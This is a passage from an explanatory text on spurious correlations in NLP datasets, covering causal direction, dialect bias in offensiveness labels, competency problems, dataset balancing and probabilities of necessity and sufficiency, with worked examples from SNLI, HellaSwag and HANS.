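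They also ran an experiment in which they chose the causal direction themselves. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to whichever version they had chosen as the effect. Unlabelled data raised BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text, by 1.8 to 4.1 points in the causal direction and by 38 points in the anticausal direction. This design removes the differences between tasks, but it may have favoured the anticausal direction, because there the model had to recover clean text from noisy text, and the extra training on unlabelled data was itself practice in removing noise.

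Another test used the idea that independent parts have the shortest total description when they are described separately. If so, describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take no more bits than describing the effect first. Jin and colleagues estimated these lengths for six sets of translations whose original language they knew. The description was shorter in the causal direction for five of the six. For English texts translated into Spanish, for example, describing the English first took 2,080 kilobits, while describing the Spanish first took 2,427. The exception was French translated into English, and Jin and colleagues suggest that the small dataset or the languages' shared grammar and meaning may explain it.

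Together these results give some reason to record whether the input or the output came first when collecting data. But they concern whole inputs and outputs, and don't identify which words in a text affect its label. The causal direction also affects which method is suitable for keeping a chosen attribute from affecting predictions.

### The disputed case of review sentiment

Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anticausal because an author's feeling about a product leads to the text. Several of the same researchers later questioned whether one direction fits all reviews. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguish reviewers who start with a verdict and then justify it from reviewers who list good and bad points before reaching one.

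Lyu and colleagues used a psychological finding called the peak-end rule to infer whether a reviewer's verdict or the text came first. When people judge an experience quickly, its most intense moment and its end have a disproportionate influence. The researchers used a classifier to give each sentence of a review a sentiment score from 1 to 5. They inferred that the verdict came first if the star rating was closer to the average score of the most extreme sentence and the last one, and that the text came first if the rating was closer to the average of all the sentences. By this test, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

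These figures are weak evidence about how people wrote the reviews, because nobody asked the reviewers. A test that carried no information about the order could also give splits close to half. The sentence scores are also a problem. In one example, a reviewer praises a bar in four sentences, which score between 4.20 and 4.67, and ends by advising people to ask for two dipping sauces "because one just won't do". The classifier gave the last sentence 1.60, although it reads as praise. The four-star rating is 0.09 from the average of all the sentences and 0.87 from the peak-end average, so the review counts as text-first. If the last sentence had scored 4.5, the distances would have been 0.49 and 0.59, nearly a tie.

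Lyu and colleagues also tested whether language models did better when the prompt described the inferred order. The results only partly support the split. On verdict-first reviews, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 76.8 with the matching prompt and 72.5 with the opposite one, but on text-first reviews it scored 54.2 with the matching prompt and 58.6 with the opposite one.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "sentiment" for different labels. A reviewer's opinion can produce both the text and the stars, in which case neither causes the other. Jin and colleagues define the label as the feeling that led the author to write, so the label causes the text, but that feeling is not quite the same as the recorded rating. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) adds the case of an outside annotator who infers the rating from the review, where the text clearly comes before the label.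 Eisenstein calls the direction "somewhat vexed" because a researcher can focus on what the writer had in mind or on what an annotator had to read. "Review sentiment" is therefore too broad a description to determine the direction, which depends on whose judgement the label records and when they made it.

### Dialect and labels for offensive language

Even when the causal direction is clear, annotators can respond to features that should not matter. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) draws the intended and recorded labels as separate variables in a causal graph. The intended label, such as whether a comment is toxic, is unobserved, and the recorded label is a measurement of it that may have systematic errors. The two labels also differ outside language, for instance when a model meant to predict reoffending learns from rearrest records.

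Sap and colleagues' study of AAE is the best-known example for text. They used an existing model to estimate the probability that a tweet was in AAE, based on its words, and compared the estimates with the labels in two large Twitter datasets. The estimated probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

Classifiers trained on the data reproduced the link. The one trained on the first dataset labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), because few AAE tweets in that dataset had any label other than "offensive", so errors on the non-offensive ones had little effect on the total.

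Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) also found the same pattern across five Twitter datasets in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. The classifiers they trained on each dataset predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in AAE than for tweets in Standard American English.

A correlation in the labels does not prove that the annotators were wrong. The first dataset Sap and colleagues studied came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets could be an unusual sample. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which workers labelled 1,351 tweets in different dialects under three conditions. Each condition had different workers and collected five judgements of each tweet. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred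 from the dialect. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

| Information shown | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the workers themselves.

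The tweets were worded the same in every condition, so the text alone did not determine the recorded label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review of bias in automated moderation, takes the result to mean that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. "Part" seems right, since workers still answered "yes" about 30% of the time even with the extra information.

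But the experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the instructions also told workers that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE. Sap and colleagues point out that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The tweets themselves stayed the same, so to measure the effect of dialect features directly, researchers would have to rewrite tweets in another dialect while preserving their meaning, and then compare the labels.

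A follow-up paper, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), complicates the explanation that white annotators misunderstand Black speakers. In its first study, 641 people rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. With only five such posts and a sample that was 13% Black, the study could have missed a modest difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative and traditionalist participants gave AAE posts somewhat higher offensiveness ratings.

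The follow-up also raises the question of whose perspective a toxicity label should represent. If the task is to predict whether an average American reader would take offence, dialect may affect the intended label, because some readers take offence at it. If the task is to identify messages that their speakers and audience understand as abusive, replacing "him" with "his ass" should not change the label. The task definition can therefore determine whether a feature is a cause of the intended label or only a source of measurement error.

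Using a feature that affects only the recorded label can raise a classifier's test score while making it worse at the real task. In an invented set of 200 harmless tweets, half are in African American English (AAE), and annotators wrongly label 60 of the AAE tweets and 10 of the others offensive. A classifier that uses only dialect and minimises its errors on these labels will classify every AAE tweet as offensive and every other tweet as harmless.

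| Classifier | Agrees with recorded labels | Agrees with intended labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uses dialect | 150 of 200 (75%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Calls every tweet harmless | 130 of 200 (65%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

Removing dialect loses 10 points on the recorded labels and gains 50 on the intended ones. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives general conditions under which leaving out a feature is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) took a similar approach with real data, training a classifier to detect toxic text while suppressing signals of African American English (AAE). This substantially reduced false alarms on AAE text with little effect on overall performance. The paper describes dialect as a confound, but if dialect influences annotators directly,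 it is a cause of the recorded label, and the reason to suppress it is that it should not affect that label.

Those experiments used older classifiers, but dialect still affects newer models' outputs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tended to prefer continuations in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in AAE, especially after constructions such as "ain't nobody". *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models portrayed African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but negatively when only the dialect implied it. These findings do not show that offensiveness labels caused the behaviour, since general language models also learn from large amounts of unlabelled text.

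### Whether "causal" can mean "legitimate"

Restricting a classifier to causal features does not exclude shortcuts if "causal" refers to the recorded label, because dialect can influence annotators without making a message offensive. It does not exclude them if "causal" refers to the predicted label either, because every shortcut a classifier uses is a cause of its predictions.

For the intended label, "causal" and "legitimate" are closer in meaning. If "not" helps make a hypothesis a contradiction, a classifier should take it into account. But this already follows from the task's definition, so calling the word causal doesn't provide a separate test of whether the classifier should use it. Evidence can also be legitimate without being a cause. Guerdan and colleagues note that a disease can affect a patient's test results, so a doctor who diagnoses the disease from those results is reasoning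 from effect to cause. Similarly, if a reviewer's opinion produced the wording of a review, the wording is good evidence of the opinion even though it didn't cause it.

Most researchers do not use causation as the criterion. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers and found a causal framing in 12 of them (4%), whereas 44% relied on whether a correlation generalises.

The best argument for equating "causal" with "legitimate" is that causal links are more likely to last. Eisenstein argues that when conditions change, usually only a few parts of the process that produced the data change. How often people say certain things varies between settings, but the basic meanings of words are more stable. Preferring causal features is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows where a classifier will be used.

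That is a good argument against relying on "Spielberg", but it does not deal with dialect. Davidson and colleagues found the link between AAE and predicted abuse in all five of their datasets, so the link was stable across datasets but still unfair. A defender of causal features could answer that dialect causes only the recorded label, and that the intended label is the one that matters. This is reasonable, but it requires someone to have already decided whose judgement of offensiveness the intended label should represent.

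## Is every correlation between one word and a label spurious?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that when a task requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. The paper therefore sets aside the distinction drawn so far between names like "Spielberg", which a classifier should ignore, and words like "wonderful" or "amazing", which help make a review favourable.

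### The argument for suspecting every word

The first premise is that people understand a text by combining its words, and that each word reveals little about the whole. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a sarcastic remark or a metaphor, so a fluent reader would not infer a reviewer's opinion from that word alone.

The second premise, according to Gardner and colleagues, is that when "amazing" goes with praise in a dataset, a classifier learns how often reviewers use the word in favourable reviews. They call this information "extra-linguistic" because it describes people's habits rather than how words combine into meanings.

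The third premise is that a test of understanding should not reward a machine for knowing those habits. The test data must therefore make every word useless on its own. With two labels, this means

P(positive | word) = 0.5 for every word

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature. With three labels, each would have a probability of one third. If the labels are equally common overall, this condition amounts to marginal independence, meaning that a single feature carries no information about the label, though a combination of features still can.

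The first two premises are fairly safe, but the third depends on the purpose of the data. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately. It is a distraction only if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. "Spurious" then means something like "able to hide a lack of understanding", which is different from "not causal".

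The figure of 0.5 does not follow from the first premise either. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review, but that is no reason to expect it there as often as in a positive one. Bell and Wang describe a similar problem with requiring correlations to generalise. One can always conceive of a dataset in which a given correlation fails, so if that were enough to make it spurious, every correlation would be spurious. The condition makes more sense as a specification for test data than as a claim about language.

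Gardner and colleagues themselves allow an exception. In one parsing task, a program decides whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, because English grammar allows almost no alternative. They say this correlation is not an artifact, although it is nearly perfect.

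### A small bias in a large dataset

To explain why real datasets break the condition, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person collecting examples from a pool that meets it. If an example contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the person rejects it with probability r and draws another. The person keeps all other examples. Gardner and colleagues claim only that people's habits produce a similar result, not that anyone works this way.

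Let f be the share of the pool that contains the word. Half of those examples are positive, so a draw is positive and contains the word with probability f/2. A draw ends in rejection with probability fr/2, and the person then starts again. The share of the finished dataset that is positive and contains the word therefore satisfies

P(positive, word) = f/2 + (fr/2) × P(positive, word)

which gives P(positive, word) = f / (2 − fr). Counting the negative examples that survive as well gives

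P(word) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) × P(word)

and so P(word) = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr). Dividing the first result by the second gives

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

The probability is 0.5 if the person rejects nothing and rises to 1 if they reject every negative example with the word. For example, if 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts contain "amazing" and r is 0.2, the person rejects 200 of the negative texts, and 1,000 of the remaining 1,800 (0.556) are positive.

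The test for such a bias compares the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that an unbiased dataset would have:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. The observed share varies around 1/(2 − r) with variance (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n), the usual formula for a proportion. The paper prints the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared, apparently by mistake. For r = 0.2 and two labels, the expected results are as follows.

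| Occurrences of the word | Share positive | Standard deviation of the share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.556 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.556 | 0.016 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.556 | 0.005 | 11.1 |

A one-sided test at the 1% level requires a z of 2.33, so it would usually miss the bias with 100 occurrences and clearly detect it with 10,000. The bias is the same size in every row, so collecting more data in the same way makes an artifact easier to detect but does not weaken it.

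Adding annotators with different habits can weaken the correlation between a word and a label, because the effects of some of their rejections cancel out. Gardner and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for habits the annotators share.

A word can have a large z and still be of little use to a classifier. If people rejected only one negative example in a hundred, the share of positive examples would be 50.25%, which is almost worthless for prediction, but a million occurrences of the word would still give a z of 5.

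### The words of SNLI

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 distinct words in SNLI. With three equally common labels, p₀ is one third. They used a 1% significance level with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words so that even one false alarm across all the tests is unlikely. A word then needs a z of about 5 to be significant.

| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed to exceed the threshold |
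|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

A very large number of words exceeded the threshold. Gururangan and colleagues had looked for artifacts with pointwise mutual information, log(p(label | word) / p(label)). When labels are equally common, this measure ranks words only by the share of their occurrences that have the label. It favours words like "nobody", and analysts must choose a cutoff to exclude words that occur only once.

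The z-score can also be high for common words that lean only slightly toward one label. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral hypotheses, perhaps because workers often added a purpose that the caption did not mention. "There" had the highest score for entailment and "near" the fifth highest.

The test treats each occurrence of a word as independent, but SNLI's workers wrote more than 200 hypotheses each on average, so one person's habits can account for many occurrences. The scores are therefore somewhat too high, and a few words just above the threshold may not belong above it. This is unlikely to change the overall result.

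The number of words above the threshold also depends on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues found many fewer in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset, so a small dataset can look cleaner than a large one written in the same way. To control for size, they compared this random sample with an equally large subset that an earlier method, Dataset Cartography, had classified as "ambiguous". The ambiguous subset had far fewer words above the threshold, and models trained on it generalised better than models trained on all the data. That fits the idea that single-word correlations harm generalisation, though ambiguous examples may differ from the rest in other useful ways.

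To find out whether models learn these correlations, Gardner and colleagues took words that appear at least 20 times and assigned each to the label for which it had the highest z. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. They ran a trained classifier on each word twice, once as the whole premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the whole hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probabilities of the label. The table shows how much higher this average was for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones.

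| Training data and model | Label | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ALBERT | Entailment | 14.7 |
| SNLI, ALBERT | Neutral | 7.9 |
| SNLI, ALBERT | Contradiction | 12.5 |
| RTE, RoBERTa | Entailment | 2.2 |

RTE is another dataset about entailment, roughly a hundred times smaller than SNLI, which probably explains the small difference.

These classifiers had clearly learned which labels the words go with, but this may not have harmed their predictions. Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the word in a sentence. Also, a classifier given only "nobody" has no better evidence than the labels the word appeared with in training, so it would be reasonable for it to lean towards contradiction. The same classifier might not give the word undue weight when given a full premise and hypothesis.

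### Pizza, sushi and "isn't"

Eisenstein answered the argument with a miniature language in which every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". The label is the sentence's sentiment, which by construction depends only on the verb and the adjective phrase, so replacing "the pizza" with "the sushi" never changes it.

A number α, between −1 and 1, controls the correlation between food and sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative sentences about pizza and positive ones about sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment without affecting it, just as "Spielberg" does.

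Two more numbers, β₊ and β₋, set how often the verb is negated. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a positive adjective ("is delicious") with probability β₊, or a negated verb and a negative adjective ("isn't disappointing") with probability 1 − β₊. A negative sentence reads "is disappointing" with probability β₋ and "isn't delicious" with probability 1 − β₋.

Suppose both numbers are 0.9. Of 100 positive sentences, 90 contain "is delicious" and 10 contain "isn't disappointing". Of 100 negative sentences, 90 contain "is disappointing" and 10 contain "isn't delicious". "Delicious" appears in 100 sentences, of which 90 are positive. "Isn't" appears in 20, of which 10 are positive, so it doesn't predict the label by itself. The table includes two other settings.

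| β₊ | β₋ | Share positive with "delicious" | Share positive with "isn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In all three settings, changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the sentiment, and so does changing "delicious" to "disappointing". The words keep their meanings across the settings, but their correlations with the label change. In the last row, neither word alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it.

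Therefore, neither marginal independence nor causal irrelevance implies the other. "Pizza" is informative about the label even though changing the word has no effect on it. Changing "isn't" reverses every label, but the word can still be uninformative. Gardner and colleagues' condition would also count the first row as biased because "delicious" is correlated with praise. That correlation exists only because reviewers use negation less than half the time, and Eisenstein objects that no reasonable definition of bias covers this.

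The condition requires α to be 0 and both β₊ and β₋ to be 0.5. It is just about plausible that reviewers like pizza and sushi equally, but much less plausible that half the people who enjoyed a meal would call it "not disappointing". A realistic grammar would add many more such requirements, and Eisenstein concludes that full independence must be extremely rare.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that even with one yes/no feature and one yes/no label, independence doesn't tell us whether changing the feature would change the label. Suppose that half of the texts with a certain word are positive, and so are half of those without it. These data are equally consistent with adding or removing the word reversing the label of no texts, all texts, or any share in between. Fawkes and Evans prove in general that no set of independences limits how often changing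 a feature would change the label.

If changing a feature never changes the label, the correlation between them must disappear once an analyst accounts for every confounder, as the "Spielberg" correlation did among films of the same quality. A correlation that remains is therefore evidence of an effect, provided that the analyst has accounted for all the confounders.

In Eisenstein's miniature language, the text causes the label, so the definitions would need restating for datasets such as SNLI, where annotators wrote text to fit a given label. The language also provides no basis for treating negation differently from adjectives. Researchers became alarmed when they found that negation predicts contradiction in NLI, but "isn't" and "delicious" affect the label in the same way in this language, and a dataset builder could make either one uninformative. Balancing "isn't" but not "delicious"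 requires a further argument about what the task should test.

### The limits of balancing

One response to all these correlations is to balance the dataset by adding or removing examples until no word favours a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that dataset builders can balance too little or too much. They illustrate too little balancing with a training set of four reviews.

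| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A classifier can still get every review in the set right by memorising pairs of words. It would call "not very good" positive, having learned that "very good" is positive, and would have to guess at "good" alone. Removing this shortcut would mean balancing pairs of words too, and the same problem recurs with longer phrases.

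Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the danger of balancing too much with the logical function "exclusive or", whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs, a dataset builder would have to add a copy of every example with the opposite output, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, if a builder balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, every text would appear equally often with every label.

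This proves that complete balancing is self-defeating, but a dataset doesn't have to be balanced completely. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether partial balancing would remove the harmful shortcuts and keep enough information for a model to learn from.

They also doubt that balancing is desirable. In their example from 2022, most people asked who the president of the United States is would answer Joe Biden, although the right answer would be different if the conversation were about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. People likewise assume that somebody who receives a gift is pleased. Such assumptions sometimes fail, but readers need them because texts leave so much out. A model trained on data without these regularities would have no such assumptions to use when a text omits something.

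The model's confidence in its default also matters. In the same paper, Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer was pleased. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. The words "great" and "surprise" may justify a slight lean towards positive, but not near-certainty. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain or ask for more information in such cases. For social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, they think a model should have no default.

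Filtering also has a practical problem. Builders of several benchmarks used a model to remove the examples it found easy, and later models solved what was left. One such benchmark is HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short text. The best score on it rose from 47% at release to 93% about two years later. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which stronger models find subtler correlations and builders respond by filtering more aggressively.

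Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that shortcuts had survived HellaSwag's filter. When they removed the opening text or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of models' answers stayed the same, including some wrong ones. Llama 3.2 1B answered 43% of questions correctly both with and without the opening, and gave the same wrong answer to 26%. But every model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. People wrote the correct endings and an early language model generated the wrong ones, and automatic annotation found utterly implausible wording among the wrong endings in 85% of questions. The filter targeted what was easy for one model, and it left a difference in quality that newer models can detect.

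Balancing can also fail because it changes the mix of examples without changing the process that produced them. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, illustrate this with Amazon reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful. They attached meaningless endings to common words, turning "the" into "thexxxx" or "theyyyy", and made the endings correlate with the label. They then trained BERT on two versions of the data, one in which helpful and unhelpful reviews were equally common and one in which the endings were also uncorrelated with the label.

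| | Labels balanced | Labels and endings balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the training data | 65.8% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy when endings carry no information | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy on the worst group, same data | 9.2% | 39.9% |

Balancing the endings made the classifier much more even-handed, but Schrouff and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy large. The loss is smaller than it appears in the first row, because the other classifier could use the endings there. On data where the endings didn't help, the fully balanced version was slightly better. Schrouff and colleagues also show that balancing one feature can leave a second one correlated with the label, and they advise drawing the causal graph before choosing a remedy.

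### Uses for the independence test

The z-test is a good way to find correlations to inspect. In Eisenstein's view, a correlation should be removed if the word predicts the label but a plausible causal account implies that changing the word would not affect the label. Computing z-scores for a whole vocabulary takes little computation and can establish whether each word predicts the label, but judging the causal account requires knowledge of the task. *UNMASK* applies a similar z-test to a classifier's predictions to choose which features are worth the effort of editing texts.

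Partial balancing can help too. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write new sentence pairs and discarded those containing the features with the highest z-scores. These features included words, word pairs, hypothesis length and overlap with the premise. The filter removed about 85% of the output from a generator trained only to imitate SNLI, so they also trained the generator to avoid these features.

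They then compared BERT classifiers on the ordinary SNLI test and on SNLI-hard, which contains the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original SNLI plus filtered new pairs | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered SNLI plus filtered new pairs | 88.1% | 82.8% |

The gains are modest, and some may come from the extra data, since both new training sets were much larger than SNLI. Wu and colleagues describe the features they filtered as "task-independent". This is doubtful for the single words they filtered, because these include "not".

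Finding no single word that correlates with the label is weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of Gardner and colleagues' test in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, and combine many simple features instead. They trained small classifiers on the words, word pairs or readability scores of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. On nine, the classifiers agreed with the correct answers more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.2 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Language models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI also did somewhat better on the questions these classifiers got right, though Pacchiardi and colleagues note that those questions may simply be easier.

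How much a single word should reveal also depends on the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only words and word pairs scored 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier did less well on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" matter. Slurs were among the words that made toxicity easy to detect. A slur would fail the independence test, but it often helps make a message toxic, so its correlation with the label is hardly spurious in the causal sense.

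The condition is most useful for designing tests of whether a system can do more than spot such words. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label. They built new datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that determines the label. One harmful request asks which printer turns out passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and the harmless version asks about "stage money notes". When a word kept appearing on only one side, they used it on the other side in later pairs. This deliberately approximates the last row of Eisenstein's table, in which a word predicts little on its own but changing it changes the label. A filter for real requests might still do better by using the telltale words, as long as people with harmful aims keep writing them.

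## Features that are necessary for a label but not sufficient

A classifier should neither ignore the word "not" nor rely on it alone. Joshi and colleagues argue that the same is true of many features that researchers call spurious. Another example is word overlap in NLI, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Replacing a shared word often breaks an entailment, but many hypotheses repeat the premise's words without following from it.

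Joshi and colleagues measure how often the label would change if a feature were different, and how often adding the feature would produce the label.

### Probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency

Take a text with feature x, label y and remaining content r. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the label would change if something else took the feature's place:

PN(x, y | r) = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, R = r, Y = y )

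Y(X ≠ x) stands for the label the text would have had with a different value of the feature. For a single word, Joshi and colleagues imagine a random replacement that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from a text that lacks the feature and has some other label. It is the probability that putting the feature in would produce y:

PS(x, y | r) = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, R = r, Y ≠ y )

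The director's name has zero probability of necessity (PN) and zero probability of sufficiency (PS) for the positive label. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other name, and adding "Spielberg" to a negative review does not make it positive. The sentence "The movie is brilliant" has a high PS for the positive label, because adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive. The word "not" in the earlier example "The differential will not grow" has a high PN for contradiction.

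These values belong to single texts, and unusual texts can give unusual values. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", changing the film's name could change the sentiment. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", removing "not" leaves the contradiction in place because of "angrily". Joshi and colleagues therefore average over texts:

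PN(x, y) = Σ PN(x, y | r) × P(r | x, y)

The sum covers every context in which the feature can appear in texts with label y, weighted by how common each context is. If removing "not" would change the label of eight in ten contradictions that contain it, its PN for contradiction is 0.8. The average PS is calculated in the same way. These averages are useful because they show how often a feature affects the label. "Titanic" technically meets the definition of a causal feature, which requires an effect in only some texts, but its average PN would be close to zero.

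Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency, and call the feature spurious if the result is above zero. Under this definition, "Spielberg" and "not" are both spurious, even though "Spielberg" is irrelevant to the label and "not" is necessary for it.

### The actor and the doctor

For word overlap, Joshi and colleagues use the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the entailed hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". They change one word of the hypothesis at a time.

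| New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment |

If these four replacements were equally likely, PN would be 3/4. Joshi and colleagues conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment, because a random replacement is more likely to change the meaning than to preserve it.

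The PN depends heavily on the choice of replacements. "The performer paid the physician" also overlaps less with the premise but still follows from it, so an experimenter who used only synonyms would find a PN near zero. Lowering the overlap requires changing words, and the first three replacements change the label because they change who did what. A high PN for overlap therefore mostly reflects the importance of the shared words' meanings.

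The same problem affects "not". Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by masking the feature, using RoBERTa-large to fill the gap with a different word, and labelling the results themselves. A model could fill the gap in "will not grow" with "also", which reverses the meaning, or with "never", which doesn't. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark they had added to the data. They used 20 examples, and even if that means 20 for each feature, the true value for negation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

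### How often negation matters

A larger manual check gives a similar figure for contradictions but very different figures for other labels. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) took 100 pairs containing negation from each of three datasets and judged whether removing the negation would change the label. This is close to measuring PN, except that the negation is deleted rather than randomly replaced. The table gives the percentage of negations whose removal would change the label in two of the datasets.

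| Correct label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 76 | 76 |
| Entailment | 62 | 22 |
| Neutral | 7 | 17 |
| All pairs | 52 | 48 |

With only 100 pairs per dataset, the figures for single labels are rough, but the gap between contradiction and neutral is large in both datasets. The gap also makes sense, because if a hypothesis concerns something the premise leaves open, its negation is usually open too. "Negation is necessary" is therefore a fair description of contradictions but a poor one of neutral pairs.

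How often negation affects the label also depends on the task. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) found that readers could ignore 63% of the negations in SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and still get the sentiment right. In QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, they could ignore 97.7%. A RoBERTa classifier did worse on examples where the negation mattered than on those where it didn't, with F1 scores of 0.86 against 0.95 on SST-2 and 0.67 against 0.92 on QNLI. The lower QNLI score is based on only about 20 examples, but the classifier did worse on important negations in all five datasets that had both kinds. Training on a dataset where negation rarely matters does little to teach a classifier how negation affects the label.

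### HANS and the limits of challenge sets

To test whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, such as a director's name, an experimenter can swap the name for another and check that the prediction stays the same. This test does not work for "not", because removing that word should change the prediction. The experimenter can instead use texts that all contain "not" but have different labels, which shows whether the classifier treats the word as sufficient for a label.

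The best-known test of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* and which targets three shortcuts. In all 30,000 pairs, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but half of the hypotheses do not follow from their premises.

| Shortcut: the premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| anything built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
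| any run of adjacent words in it | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

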